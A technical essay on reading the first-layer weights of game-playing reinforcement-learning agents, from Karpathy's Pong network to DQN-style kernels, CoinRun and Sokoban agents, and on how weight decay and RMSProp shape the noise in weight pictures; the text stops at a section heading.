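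When the product of the three factors is negative on average, the updates flatten the stripes. Stripes should therefore grow along paths where moves in the neuron's preferred direction tended to be followed by better outcomes than moves in the other direction. Karpathy's discount factor of 0.99 gives nearly the same credit to every step of the ball's approach, which might explain why a neuron's stripes run along a whole path instead of a short stretch of it.

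This account leaves out several complications. The program adds up the gradients from ten episodes before it updates the weights, and RMSProp then rescales each weight's step separately, so the changes at the two positions are not exactly equal and opposite. Because of the frame skip, the ball does not appear at the same points in every rally, which should blur narrow stripes more than wide ones. Paths also cross, and each weight at a crossing gets updates from every path that passes through it.

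Training the same network without the ReLU would test this explanation. Every frame would then pass back a gradient, and with equal credit along a path, the additions and subtractions would cancel everywhere except at the path's two ends. If stripes still appeared, the explanation would be wrong. Nobody appears to have published this test either.

### A second set of pictures

The closest thing to a replication is Phon-Amnuaisuk's set of 72 weight pictures. He writes that a clear pattern that one could see as the ball's trajectory emerged only after training, and his caption adds that the paddles' paths are also visible. The comparison with untrained weights makes it unlikely that the paths come from the way he drew the pictures.

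Unlike Karpathy, he used three outputs and a lower discount factor, and trained the network by minimising the squared error between its outputs and partly random labels. Ball paths in the weights evidently don't depend on Karpathy's exact settings. But both agents played the same Atari game on 80 × 80 difference frames, so we can't tell from these pictures whether the paths would also appear with other kinds of input.

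Phon-Amnuaisuk does not mention alternating black and white, but a neuron with a solid bright line in its weights would respond only as the ball entered the line, not all along the path as his explanation implies. Either his lines alternate like Karpathy's, or they vary in brightness in some other way, or the neurons do much less than he supposes. He also compares the weight rows to a dictionary whose entries combine to represent any frame. That could be right, but the entries would then represent the ball's movements, since a stationary ball doesn't appear in the input.

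He concludes that the first-layer weights show a strong correlation between ball trajectories and appropriate actions, but he does not report a correlation coefficient or define an appropriate action. The pictures also omit the output weights, which are needed to connect a path to an action. A simple way to measure the paths themselves would be to compute the share of a row's total squared weight that lies along its best-fitting line, and compare it with the same share after shuffling the row.

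The paddle traces have to be read separately because a paddle is much longer than the ball. In JAXAtari's code, the paddles are 4 pixels wide and 16 tall, or 2 by 8 after halving. When a paddle moves by one row, the change in the neuron's response depends on the difference between weights 8 rows apart, at the paddle's two ends. Weights that alternate down the paddle's column would therefore detect this movement best with a cycle of 16 rows. Fine alternation in that column would be harder to explain as a response to the paddle's movement.

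The weights in the opponent's column are worth checking even when a neuron has an obvious ball path. Neuwirth and Riley trained one agent against an opponent that always followed the ball, as they say the Atari opponent does. After about 6,000 rounds of training, the agent often won 21 points in an episode. Against a person, or an opponent that followed the ball only when it was approaching, the same agent did no better than random moves. They suspect it had learned to use the opponent's paddle as an extra sign of where the ball was. They inferred this from the scores without examining the weights, so other explanations are possible, such as unfamiliar ball paths. If they are right, part of what looks like a response to the ball in Karpathy's network may be a response to the opponent's paddle.

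### From a path to a move

A path in the weight row shows when the neuron fires, and the sign of its output weight shows whether firing makes UP more or less likely. Suppose a striped line runs from the upper middle of the screen down to the right and meets the agent's paddle column three quarters of the way down. The neuron's output weight is −0.4, and it fires at 1.0 on every second frame while the ball follows the line. Each firing lowers the log-odds of UP by 0.4, which reduces P(UP) from 0.50 to 0.40 on that frame if the other neurons cancel out. This neuron therefore makes DOWN more likely when the ball is heading towards the lower part of the agent's side.

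Over ten frames on the line, this small push would lower the agent's average number of UP moves from 5 to 4.5. A second neuron with the same output weight and exactly opposite input weights would fire on the frames when the first does not, and together they would lower the average to 4. A reader who finds one striped neuron therefore has reason to look for another with black and white reversed. The correlation between the two weight rows would be close to −1.

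The meaning of the network's output should also be checked, because it can differ between versions of the game. Karpathy's program computes the probability of action 2 and treats it as UP. The Farama Foundation lists action 2 as RIGHT, a name left over from the console's general set of controls. In JAXAtari's code, RIGHT moves the paddle down. A reader who trained an agent on one version and interpreted its weights using the other's labels would get every neuron's direction wrong. Sending action 2 to the game a few times shows which way the paddle moves.

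Even with the right labels, the sensible push for a given path isn't obvious. A ball heading for the lower part of the screen calls for DOWN only if the paddle is above it, and a paddle at rest doesn't appear in the difference frame. Neuwirth and Riley found that their agents did badly when either paddle stood still, and removed the option of not moving from both players. Karpathy's agent also learned to wait for the ball and then dash to catch it with the edge of the paddle, which sent it back fast and at a steep angle. For an agent that plays like this, a neuron that pushes the paddle away from the ball early in the ball's approach could be part of good play.

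According to the Farama Foundation, the Pong-v0 environment has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so the paddle does not always follow the agent's choice. The output weight describes only the neuron's effect on that choice.

### With a single frame as input

If the network received the current screen without subtracting the previous one, the ball's contribution would be the weight at its current position. A solid line of 0.5 would give 0.5 at every point on the path, whatever the ball's speed or direction. Stripes would leave the neuron inactive at half the points, even for a slow ball, so training would be less likely to produce them. If the account of stripe formation is right, an agent trained on single frames should have more solid lines in its weights.

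Each paddle would also contribute 16 pixels on every frame, even when still. A neuron could then respond to a combination such as a ball on a certain path with the agent's paddle above it. A network trained on difference frames can't do this while the paddle is still. But a single frame doesn't directly show which way the ball is going.

One informal report of such an agent comes from a commenter on Karpathy's code, who wrote that a version using only the current screen and a squared-error loss had outperformed the original. The commenter attributed this to luck, and because the version changed both the input and the loss, the result is little evidence about the effect of the input. The comment includes no pictures of the weights.

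Karpathy wrote that a network should ideally receive at least two frames to detect motion, and that he used the difference between two frames to keep things simple. With two separate frames, each pixel position has one weight for the newer frame and another for the older. The difference-frame network is the special case in which the second weight is always the negative of the first. Without that restriction, a neuron could have a solid line of positive weights on the newer frame and zeros on the older one, and it would respond to the ball anywhere along its path.

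## Reading convolutional kernels that see several frames

Most agents that learn from a screen receive the last few frames as separate images instead of a difference frame, because a single frame often doesn't reveal motion, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The usual design goes back to DQN, the Atari-playing network that *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced. Like the agents in the Atari Model Zoo, DQN receives four 84 × 84 frames and has 8 × 8 kernels in its first layer. DQN's 16 kernels move across the screen in steps of four pixels. The network outputs an estimated value for each action instead of a probability, but its first layer can be read the same way as a policy network's.

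### One pattern at 400 positions

The kernel fits at 20 positions across and 20 down, so it produces 400 outputs for each observation. In a fully connected layer, the same computation would take 400 rows of 28,224 weights. Every row would contain the same 256 numbers, shifted to a different part of the screen, and zeros everywhere else. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the kernel's reuse of weights parameter sharing and lists needing fewer weights as one of its benefits. DQN's first layer has 4,096 weights (not counting biases), compared with 1.28 million in Karpathy's.

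A kernel can't show a path across the screen the way one of Karpathy's neurons can, with its separate weight at every pixel between the two paddles. A kernel covers less than 1% of the screen and treats a ball at the top exactly like a ball at the bottom. The ball's location is recorded only by which of the kernel's 400 outputs is active, and only a later layer can use that information. A convolutional agent may well have units tuned to whole paths, but they would be in layers whose weights don't connect directly to pixels.

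Fixed scenery is a partial exception. The Atari Model Zoo paper (Such et al.) describes a first-layer kernel, from an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest, that always responded most strongly at the same place on the screen. The paper suggests that later layers could use it as a landmark. The kernel's weights don't encode that location. The kernel responds most strongly there because the game draws the matching scenery nowhere else, so the reader has to look at the game to find the location.

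Because the kernel moves in four-pixel steps, a pattern made of single pixels matches it exactly at only one of the 16 possible offsets from its grid. To detect a small object anywhere, the network needs either a broader pattern or several kernels with the same pattern in shifted positions. Kernels that look like near-copies of each other, shifted by a pixel or two, may therefore work together to detect the same object.

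### Motion as a change between tiles

An example kernel has weights on only two neighbouring pixels in each of two frames. In the previous frame's tile, the left pixel has weight +1 and the right pixel has weight −1. The signs are reversed in the current frame's tile. The background is 0 and a small dot has the value 1. The last column gives the ReLU output after adding a bias of −1.

| What the dot does | Previous frame | Current frame | Sum | Output with ReLU | Output with bias and ReLU |
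|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from left to right | +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Moves from right to left | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Stays on the left | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stays on the right | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Appears on the right | 0 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Disappears from the left | +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bias, which Karpathy's neurons lack, makes the kernel respond only to movement from left to right. Without it, a dot crossing from right to left still makes the kernel fire twice, once as it arrives on the right pixel and once as it leaves the left one.

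In the two tiles, the white pixel moves from left to right, just as the dot does. The same rule works for larger kernels. If a white patch moves two pixels to the right between tiles, the kernel responds most strongly to objects that move two pixels to the right between frames. If the patch stays in place, the kernel responds to a still shape when the patch keeps its sign, and to something that appears or vanishes when the sign changes. Another first-layer kernel in the Seaquest agent responded to blinking objects, including the submarine and its oxygen meter, which blink when the oxygen runs low.

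A kernel's width limits the speeds it can follow. In JAXAtari's version of Pong, the ball starts with a horizontal speed of one screen pixel per game frame. If the agent sees every fourth frame, as is common, the ball moves about two pixels between observations once the image is shrunk to 84 × 84. At that speed, it can stay inside an 8-pixel window for all four frames. At double the speed, it stays inside for only two, so a kernel tuned to the fast ball should have its pattern in two neighbouring tiles and little in the others.

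In a greyscale frame, the background has some brightness, unlike in a difference frame, where it is zero. Every weight over the background therefore contributes to the sum. A ball darker than its surroundings matches black weights better than white ones. Some programs subtract the average image first, which removes most of the scenery and gives dark objects negative values.

### Kernels from seven training algorithms

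The Atari Model Zoo is the largest published collection of these kernels. It compares seven algorithms on 55 games. A2C, IMPALA, DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X learn by following gradients. ES and Deep GA are evolutionary: they try random changes to the weights and favour those that score well. Such and colleagues took trained DQN and Rainbow agents from an earlier release called Dopamine, and trained at least three agents per game with each of the other five algorithms.

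The gradient-trained kernels sometimes look like edge detectors, with a light band beside a dark one. Networks trained to classify photographs nearly always develop edge detectors, and theirs are crisper. Such and colleagues suggest that Atari screens lack the visual complexity of natural images. The evolved kernels look less regular, even in agents that play about as well as the gradient-trained ones.

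Kernels look more random where gradient training failed. DQN and A2C often failed at the game Venture, and their kernels for that game consistently resemble noise across runs. Kernels that look like noise can therefore be a sign that the agent learned little, but evolved agents can have such kernels and still play well.

The update rules may explain the difference. A gradient update to a weight is proportional to the value of its pixel, and neighbouring pixels in a game image usually have the same value. Neighbouring weights therefore get similar updates, which should produce smooth patches. An evolutionary algorithm tries random changes that are independent for each weight. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

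The researchers made all of these comparisons by eye, from examples they chose as representative. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) describe the Zoo's result as a positive correlation between spatial structure and performance, but Such and colleagues report no correlation coefficient.

Dai and colleagues proposed scoring kernels by entropy instead of judging them by eye. Their method subtracts a kernel's average weight and uses a Fourier transform to split the rest into waves of different widths and directions. It then computes each wave's share p of the total power and the entropy of these shares, −Σ p ln p. A kernel with one clean set of stripes scores low because a single wave has all the power, while random weights score high because their power is spread over many waves.

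For an 8 × 8 kernel, clean stripes typically score 0.7 and random weights about 3.7. Dai and colleagues note that the measure misses strongly localised features. A kernel with a single nonzero weight spreads its power evenly and scores 4.1, the highest possible value, so a detector for a one-pixel ball would score as less structured than noise.

They applied the measure to simulated robot arms that learned to reach a target from camera images. Some agents trained with normal visuals and others with colours and textures that changed at random on every step. The second group developed kernels with larger weights or more spatial structure, depending on the robot and on whether the agent also received its joint positions. Both groups learned the task almost perfectly, so failed training can't explain the differences.

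### How much weight the past gets

In the gradient-trained agents of the Zoo, the same pattern often appears in all four tiles but gets fainter towards the oldest frame. Such and colleagues measured this fading by averaging the absolute weights in each tile and dividing by the average for the current frame. Average weights were smaller for past frames than for the current one in A2C, DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X, but not in the evolved agents or in random kernels.

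Weight decay is an unlikely cause of the fading, though it could in principle shrink weights that training rarely reinforces. Such and colleagues point out that ES also used L2 regularisation, with a coefficient of 0.005, and its weights didn't fade, so a penalty on weights isn't enough by itself. The penalty might still cause fading when combined with gradient training, but the settings they list for A2C and Ape-X include no such penalty.

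Their explanation for the fading is that the current frame influences the gradient more. If a pixel has the same value in all four frames, its four weights get identical updates, so still scenery can't make one tile stronger than another. The fading must therefore come from objects that move, blink or appear, and their current position usually matters most for the next action.

Strong weights on old frames might indicate that the agent uses its short memory. To apply this idea to DQN, Such and colleagues divided the average weight on the three past frames by the average weight on the current one, then ranked the 55 games by the result. They compared the ranking with the results of *Memory Lens* (Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin, 2016), which measured memory without using the network's weights.

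Dann and colleagues trained 49 DQN agents, one per game, and recorded 10,000 games played by each. They estimated how much adding the previous frame to the current one improves prediction of the agent's action, and repeated this for the two frames before that. To see what chance would produce, they replaced the actions with random ones 100 times and kept only results above the 95th percentile.

Such and colleagues report that this method identified eight games in which the agent used memory. Three of them rank in the top four by weights, and six rank in the top twelve. If all 49 games appear in both collections, a random ranking would put about two of the eight in the top twelve, and would put six or more there about once in 700 tries. The two groups examined different networks, so the agreement probably reflects what the games require.

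Still, with 49 games and three past frames, Dann and colleagues made 147 comparisons, and about seven would pass a 5% test by chance, so some of the eight games may be false alarms. The weight ratio can also mislead because consecutive frames are nearly identical. For an object that isn't moving, a weight of 0.25 in each of the four tiles gives the same response as a weight of 1 in the newest tile and zeros in the rest. The first kernel appears to rely heavily on the older frames, but they add no information about this object. The ratio is therefore better suited to comparing games than to interpreting a single kernel.

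### Pictures of inputs instead of weights

Another way to present a kernel is to show the input it responds to most. In *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play Using Offline Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2014), Guo, Singh and colleagues did this for a network with DQN's layout, which they trained to copy the choices of a slow planning program that had played each game 800 times. For four of the 16 first-layer kernels in the Seaquest network, they show the patches of the game, 8 × 8 pixels over four frames, that gave the strongest response. They label them "submarine", "enemy", "diver" and "enemy+diver", and conclude that the kernels capture parts of objects and how they move.

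The pictures are much easier to recognise than weights, but partly because they are pieces of the game. A kernel with random weights also has a best-matching patch, and in Seaquest that patch could easily contain a submarine. Guo and colleagues show no untrained kernels for comparison and don't say how they chose the four. Their first layer also uses tanh, which passes on negative sums as well as positive ones, so the patches with the highest response show only one side of what a kernel signals.

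A third kind of picture comes from starting with random noise and adjusting the pixels until the unit responds as strongly as possible. For a first-layer unit, this adds little to a picture of the weights, because the unit computes a weighted sum and the best input is simply bright where the weight is positive and dark where it is negative. Using this method, Such and colleagues got edge-like images for first-layer kernels in Seaquest, consistent with the weights. For the third convolutional layer of agents playing Pong, they got vertical lines and small ball-like objects, but they caution that these need further checking.

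### Memorised colours in CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps past enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. The game generates each level at random. In 2020, researchers studied an agent that had trained on the game for about two billion steps and failed only one level in 200. The agent's first layer has 16 kernels of 7 × 7 pixels.

The agent sees a single colour frame, so each kernel has three tiles, for red, green and blue, and can't show motion. The game shows the agent's speed as two grey squares of varying shade in the top left corner. Since the network applies each kernel everywhere, any feature that responds to those squares also responds to similar shades elsewhere. For example, a feature deeper in the network that detects coins also responds to the speed square when it is white.

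The researchers describe the agent's low-level features as mostly memorised colour configurations. The game draws only a handful of objects, so the agent can tell them apart by a few coloured pixels and doesn't need the general-purpose edge detectors of a photo classifier. When the researchers optimised images from noise, the first layer gave results comparable to those from a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, but deeper layers gave only featureless clouds of colour. They tried several remedies, including a version of the game with randomly generated artwork, but none helped.

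They did find readable features in the third of the five convolutional layers, where separate features respond to coins, buzzsaws, enemies and the edges of platforms. Editing the weights to blind the agent to buzzsaws made it run into them far more often. The random generator varies the arrangement of exactly these objects, which led the researchers to propose the diversity hypothesis. It holds that a network will usually develop readable features at a given level of abstraction, such as that of whole objects, if and only if its training data are varied enough at that level. They reason that an agent trained on too few situations can memorise them, so training doesn't favour features that also work elsewhere.

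To test this, they trained two agents at each training-set size, from 100 to 100,000 levels. Two researchers independently judged eight features of each agent by whether each responded consistently to the same kind of object and whether its effect on the agent's predicted success made sense. The table averages the published figures.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Lowest and highest rating |
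|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

Every agent completed more than 99% of the levels it had trained on, so even the agents with unreadable features had learned their training task well. The rise in interpretability between 1,000 and 10,000 levels is too large to come from disagreement between the judges. At the low end, however, the judges sometimes disagreed widely. For one agent, one judge rated 53% of the features interpretable and the other rated 9%.

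The researchers also note that the judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, because agents trained on few levels made suspiciously smooth predictions of their own success. The judges also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which introduces selection bias. The researchers call the results primarily illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

For first-layer kernels the evidence is weaker still, because all the rated features were in the third convolutional layer. The memorised colours fit the hypothesis, but they are among the observations that inspired it. More independent support comes from Dai and colleagues' robot arms, where random colours and textures changed the kernels. The random artwork in CoinRun made no visible difference, but the researchers judged this from optimised images, not the structure of the weights.

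Pong neither clearly supports nor clearly contradicts the hypothesis. It has one screen layout and very few objects, so the hypothesis seems to predict unreadable features, yet Karpathy's pictures show ball paths. Those paths vary from rally to rally, which may be enough variety to produce readable features. Until someone defines how much variety is enough, and at which level, the hypothesis is compatible with either result.

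### Early layers in more recent agents

The few recent studies of early layers mostly examine activity or combinations of layers, seldom the first-layer weights alone. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, plotted the first-layer activity of an agent that steers a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. The kernels responded to walls, paths and corners, but none responded specifically to the mouse or the cheese, although each has its own colour. In the next block of layers, some units responded near the mouse, but none singled out the cheese. Trim and Grayston judged these responses by eye.

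Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, are concerned that kernel positions overlap. With 8 × 8 kernels and steps of four pixels, most pixels fall inside four windows, so one object can activate a kernel at several positions and the network's activity shows its location only roughly. They propose placing the windows side by side in the first layers and adding overlapping layers later. They say that windows without overlap lose parameter sharing, but the kernel still applies the same weights in every window. The more obvious drawback is that motion is harder to detect. With overlap, some window always contains both the start and end of a sideways step of up to four pixels, whereas with 8-pixel windows side by side, half of all four-pixel steps cross a boundary and no single window contains both positions.

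Sometimes the first layer can't be read without the next one. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent's individual first-layer kernels have no fixed meaning because there is no nonlinearity between its first two convolutional layers. One could mix the first layer's outputs in any reversible linear way and undo the mixing in the second layer without changing the agent's behavior.

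The solution is to multiply the layers together. Two 4 × 4 kernels in a row cover 7 × 7 pixels, and the 3 × 3 kernel that feeds the agent's memory extends this to 9 × 9. The combined kernels connect screen colours to maps in the agent's memory, where a high value on a square means the agent plans to push a box from there in a certain direction. In the map for pushes to the right, for example, a box activates squares to its right and a target activates squares to its left.

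Each of these kernels marks only the beginning or end of a route. Other kernels, which connect the agent's memory to itself, extend the route by one square each time the network applies them. Taufeeque and colleagues found such kernels in the agent they studied and in four others trained separately. A small kernel whose weights show only a single step can therefore produce a path when the network applies it repeatedly.

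## Noise in the pictures and what weight decay removes

Karpathy assumed that L2 regularisation would have reduced the speckle in his weight pictures, but he published no network trained with it. His guess agrees with a rule of thumb from image classification that noisy first-layer kernels are a sign of too little training or too little regularisation. The Pong network's update rule and a few constants in the program show where the speckle probably comes from and how much of it weight decay would remove.

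### What a weight row is made of

Adding up a neuron's weight updates over all frames gives the gradient for its whole row:

gradient of row i = Σₜ Aₜ · (yₜ − pₜ) · uᵢ · fᵢₜ · xₜ

Here xₜ is the entire difference frame at time t, and fᵢₜ is 1 if neuron i fires on that frame and 0 if it doesn't. A, y − p and u again stand for the outcome, the error in the predicted move and the output weight. Everything in front of xₜ is a single number, so each frame adds a scaled copy of itself to the row. With plain gradient updates, the trained row is therefore

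final row = starting row + weighted sum of the difference frames on which the neuron fired.

Any ball path must come from the second term. The first term is random, and nothing in the update rule removes it.

The constants appear in dwhit's copy of the program, published as *Training a Neural Network ATARI Pong agent with Policy Gradients*. dwhit says the copy changes only how the program saves its progress. The first-layer weights start as random numbers with a standard deviation of 1/√6400, or 0.0125, and the output weights start as random numbers with a standard deviation of 1/√200, or about 0.07. The learning rate is 0.0001.

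A pixel that never changes is zero in every difference frame, so the gradient for its weight is always zero and the weight keeps its starting value. RMSProp doesn't alter this, because it only rescales the gradient. The same is true of a pixel that changes only on frames where the neuron is off.

Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, derived a general version of this result for linear networks. Directions in which the training inputs never vary form a "frozen subspace", where the weights keep their starting values however long training lasts. These weights don't affect performance on the training data, but they can harm it on new inputs. For example, if a 100-pixel object appeared in a part of the Pong screen that never changed during training, it would shift each neuron's pre-activation by a random amount of about 0.125, because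 100 random weights of typical size 0.0125 add up to about ten times that size.

### Why most of the speckle is probably left over from the start

Most pixels in Pong probably change at some point during a training run. At 1,000 observations per episode, the agent receives 8 million over 8,000 episodes. The ball changes up to four pixels each time, which averages up to about 5,000 changes per pixel. The ball also enters the strip behind a paddle whenever a player misses.

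Even a pixel that changes often can have a weight that is mostly its starting value. With RMSProp's rescaling, a typical update moves any such weight by about 0.0001. If the gradient always points the same way, 800 updates move the weight by about 0.08. If the gradient's direction is random each time, the steps mostly cancel and the weight drifts by only about √800 × 0.0001, or 0.0028.

This drift is the second source of noise in the pictures, and it results from the crude way policy gradients assign credit. By this estimate, it is less than a quarter of the starting noise. RMSProp's running average starts at zero, so the first few dozen updates are larger than 0.0001, which raises the drift to roughly 0.0036. Even with this increase, the starting values account for more than 90% of the variance of the noise.

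The estimate assumes that the random parts of successive updates are independent. If the same chance errors persist over many updates, the drift could be much larger.

In a picture where a weight of 0.08 is fully white, a typical starting weight is 20 grey levels from mid-grey, while a drift of 0.0028 is between 4 and 5 levels. The starting weights alone would therefore produce visible speckle. Longer training would make the speckle fainter relative to the strongest weights, since ten times as many updates could raise those weights to 0.8 without enlarging the starting values. This fits the rule of thumb's claim about too little training.

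Subtracting the starting weights from the final ones would test the estimate without any regularisation. If most of the speckle disappears, it was left over from the starting weights. dwhit's copy saves the weights every 100 episodes, but the first file comes after ten updates, when some weights may already have moved by 0.005. The test therefore needs one more line of code to save the weights before training begins.

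### Decay applied directly to the weights

The simplest form of weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − αλ at each update, where α is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. To halve the starting values in 800 updates, λ must satisfy

(1 − 0.0001 · λ)⁸⁰⁰ = 1/2,

which gives λ ≈ 8.7. This is enormous by normal standards. Coefficients between 0.0001 and 0.01 are common, and even 0.01 would remove less than 0.1% of the starting noise over the whole run.

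The table estimates what larger coefficients would do, assuming that each update moves a weight by 0.0001 before decay.

| Part of the weight after 800 updates | No decay | λ = 8.7 | λ = 87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left over from the start | 0.0125 | 0.0062 | 0.00001 |
| Drift from random gradients | 0.0028 | 0.0021 | 0.0008 |
| Built up by a steady gradient | 0.080 | 0.058 | 0.0115 |
| Both kinds of noise, relative to the steady part | 16% | 11% | 7% |

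Weight decay makes the picture cleaner, but only by removing the starting values. It also shrinks the drift, but it shrinks the steady part at least as much. Without decay, the steady part is 28 times as large as the drift. The ratio is about the same at λ = 8.7 and falls to 15 at λ = 87.

Stronger decay leaves more randomness in a weight because the weight averages over fewer updates. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Wang and Aitchison showing that weights trained with AdamW, a common optimiser that applies decay directly, behave like a moving average of past updates. The decay coefficient helps set how far back the average reaches. In the Pong example, it reaches back 1/(αλ) updates, or about 1,150 for λ = 8.7 and 115 for λ = 87.

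### An L2 term that passes through RMSProp

Many programs instead add the L2 penalty to the training objective, which subtracts λw from each weight's gradient before RMSProp rescales it. If the pixel never changes, this term is the whole gradient. RMSProp then divides the term by its own recent size, so λ cancels out and the weight moves towards zero by about 0.0001 per update. A weight of 0.0125 therefore reaches zero in about 125 updates.

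With the program's constants, the removal starts faster and ends more slowly. Because the running average starts at zero, the first step is ten times as large, and half the weight is gone after about 18 updates. The steps then get shorter because the weight and its gradient are smaller than they were recently. After 125 updates, about 2% of the weight remains. The program doesn't save the running averages, so restarting it from a saved file brings back the large first steps.

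The coefficient cancels only if the penalty's gradient is large compared with 0.00001, a constant the program adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. At λ = 0.01, the constant slows the decay a little, and about 8% of the weight remains after 125 updates. For much smaller coefficients, the constant makes up most of the denominator, and dividing by it multiplies the penalty by nearly 100,000. A coefficient of about 0.00009 then halves an idle weight in 800 updates, while direct decay needs a coefficient of 8.7.

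The same penalty has very little effect at pixels that the ball visits. Suppose that in each update, such a pixel changes on ten frames where the neuron fires. With A around 1, y − p around 0.5 and an output weight of 0.07, each frame contributes about 0.035 to the gradient. The signs vary, so the total is typically around 0.1 in size. For a weight of 0.0125 and λ = 0.01, the L2 term is 0.000125, roughly a thousandth of that. RMSProp divides both by about 0.1, so the penalty removes less than 1% of the weight over 800 updates. Halving the weight in that time would take a λ of about 0.9.

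Karpathy's guess is right only for some coefficients and some ways of applying them. Adding a small L2 term to his program would probably have cleaned up the pixels that never change but left the speckle almost intact everywhere the ball goes, which is most of the court. A much larger coefficient would reduce the speckle there too, but would also shrink the ball paths.

### Weight patterns that no input touches

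Even when every pixel changes, some combinations of weights may have no effect on any frame. For example, the weights in a column of pixels might alternate between +c and −c from row to row. With JAXAtari's dimensions, the ball covers two neighbouring rows of the shrunken screen and a paddle covers eight, so the positive and negative weights under either object cancel, except where the edge of the screen cuts it off. Plain gradient updates therefore leave this alternating part of the neuron's weights at its starting value, although each pixel in the column gets many updates. RMSProp disturbs the pattern somewhat because it rescales each weight by a different amount.

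Direct weight decay shrinks such patterns along with everything else, and plain gradient updates don't rebuild them. *Minnorm training* (2018) demonstrates the benefit with an algorithm that searches for the smallest weights that fit the training data. In a linear model, the algorithm eventually performed as well as a network whose frozen weights the researchers had set to zero by hand.

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, give a general result for networks trained with an L2 penalty. When training has converged, the penalty and the rest of the gradient cancel exactly. For the Pong network, this would mean

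row i = (1/λ) × average over frames of Aₜ · (yₜ − pₜ) · uᵢ · fᵢₜ · xₜ.

The starting row no longer appears in the equation, and the weights consist entirely of difference frames that the agent met. Boix-Adsera and colleagues tested a related formula, which involves products of the weights, on image classifiers with five hidden layers, and found that its two sides were highly correlated across the layers at convergence. But an agent's data change as it learns, and 800 updates are probably too few for convergence, so the equation is a better description of the direction in which decay pushes Karpathy's weights than of their final values.

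*Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) found a similar effect in networks that predict numbers from images. The layers' weights lined up with their input signals when the decay coefficient was 0.005, but not when it was 0.0005 or lower. Too high a coefficient hindered learning.

Weight decay may also make it safer to read a heavily weighted pixel as an important one. The Neural Feature Ansatz is a conjecture that, after training, the first layer puts its strongest weights on the inputs to which the output is most sensitive. Formally, it relates the matrix WᵀW of first-layer weights to a power of the average outer product of the output's gradients. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves a version for linear networks, with a power of one over the number of layers. If the layers start with unbalanced weights, the relation holds in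 the long run when training includes weight decay.

Karpathy's layers do start unbalanced, but his network isn't linear. Tansley and colleagues also constructed nonlinear networks that violate the relation while fitting their training data as closely as desired, so we can't assume the relation holds in Pong.

### Balancing a neuron's input and output weights

Doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weight leaves the policy unchanged but changes the L2 penalty. If its row of input weights has norm n and its output weight has size |u|, rescaling them by c and 1/c gives a penalty proportional to c²n² + u²/c². This is smallest when the two terms are equal, so weight decay pushes each neuron's row norm towards the size of its output weight.

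In Karpathy's program, a typical row starts with a norm n of 0.0125 × 80 = 1 and an output weight u of 0.07. A balanced neuron with the same effect on play would have 0.27 for both, and its L2 penalty would be a seventh as large. Without weight decay, small plain gradient steps change n² and u² by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. The L2 penalty shrinks this difference.

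The weights in a balanced row are about a quarter of their original size, so the row looks much fainter when drawn with the same value for full white, even though the neuron does exactly the same thing. Balance also makes the neurons easier to rank, because in a fully balanced network the norm of the row alone puts them in the same order as the norm times the output weight.

Decay also discourages neurons that cancel each other. Suppose two neurons have identical rows with a clear ball path, and their output weights are 0.3 and −0.3. Both look like ball detectors, but together they never affect the move. Shrinking both weights equally lowers the penalty without changing the policy. *How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features* (2024) uses this effect in a proof that networks with one hidden layer can recover the features of another network from examples. The proof applies to the final stage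 of supervised learning with squared error, when the network is already close to the answer. If something similar happens in policy networks, decay would leave fewer neurons with convincing pictures but no net effect on play.

### What decay costs

Weight decay also shrinks weights that the agent needs. Suppose a weight gets a steady gradient for the first 200 updates, until the agent handles the corresponding ball path well, and then gets none. Without decay, the weight stays at 0.02. With direct decay, it ends at 0.011 for λ = 8.7 and near zero for λ = 87. In practice, the agent would start to miss those balls again as the weight faded, and the gradient would return, but the weight would probably settle at a lower value than before.

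Weight decay also fades the traces of rare situations. Under the convergence equation, a weight is its average gradient divided by λ, so a path that the ball takes once in a hundred rallies leaves a much fainter trace than a common one, though it may be just as important for winning those points. Faint lines in a heavily decayed picture may therefore still be important.

*The Art of Regularization* (2016) shows an extreme case with a one-layer network that classifies handwritten digits. The post draws the network's weights as 28 × 28 pictures for several regularisation methods. With L2, the weights ranged from −0.062 to 0.094, compared with −1.95 to 1.64 without it, and accuracy fell from 93.2% to 76.0%. The author chose very strong settings to exaggerate the differences, so the size of the accuracy drop is a poor guide to ordinary use.

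The post also describes a method that adds random variation to each weight. A network regularised this way reached 91.5% accuracy, close to that of the unregularised network, but all its weights were positive and its pictures looked very different. Evidently, a reader can see quite different patterns in two networks that do a task about equally well, partly because of how they were regularised. The post doesn't measure which pictures are easier to read.

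### Evidence from reinforcement learning

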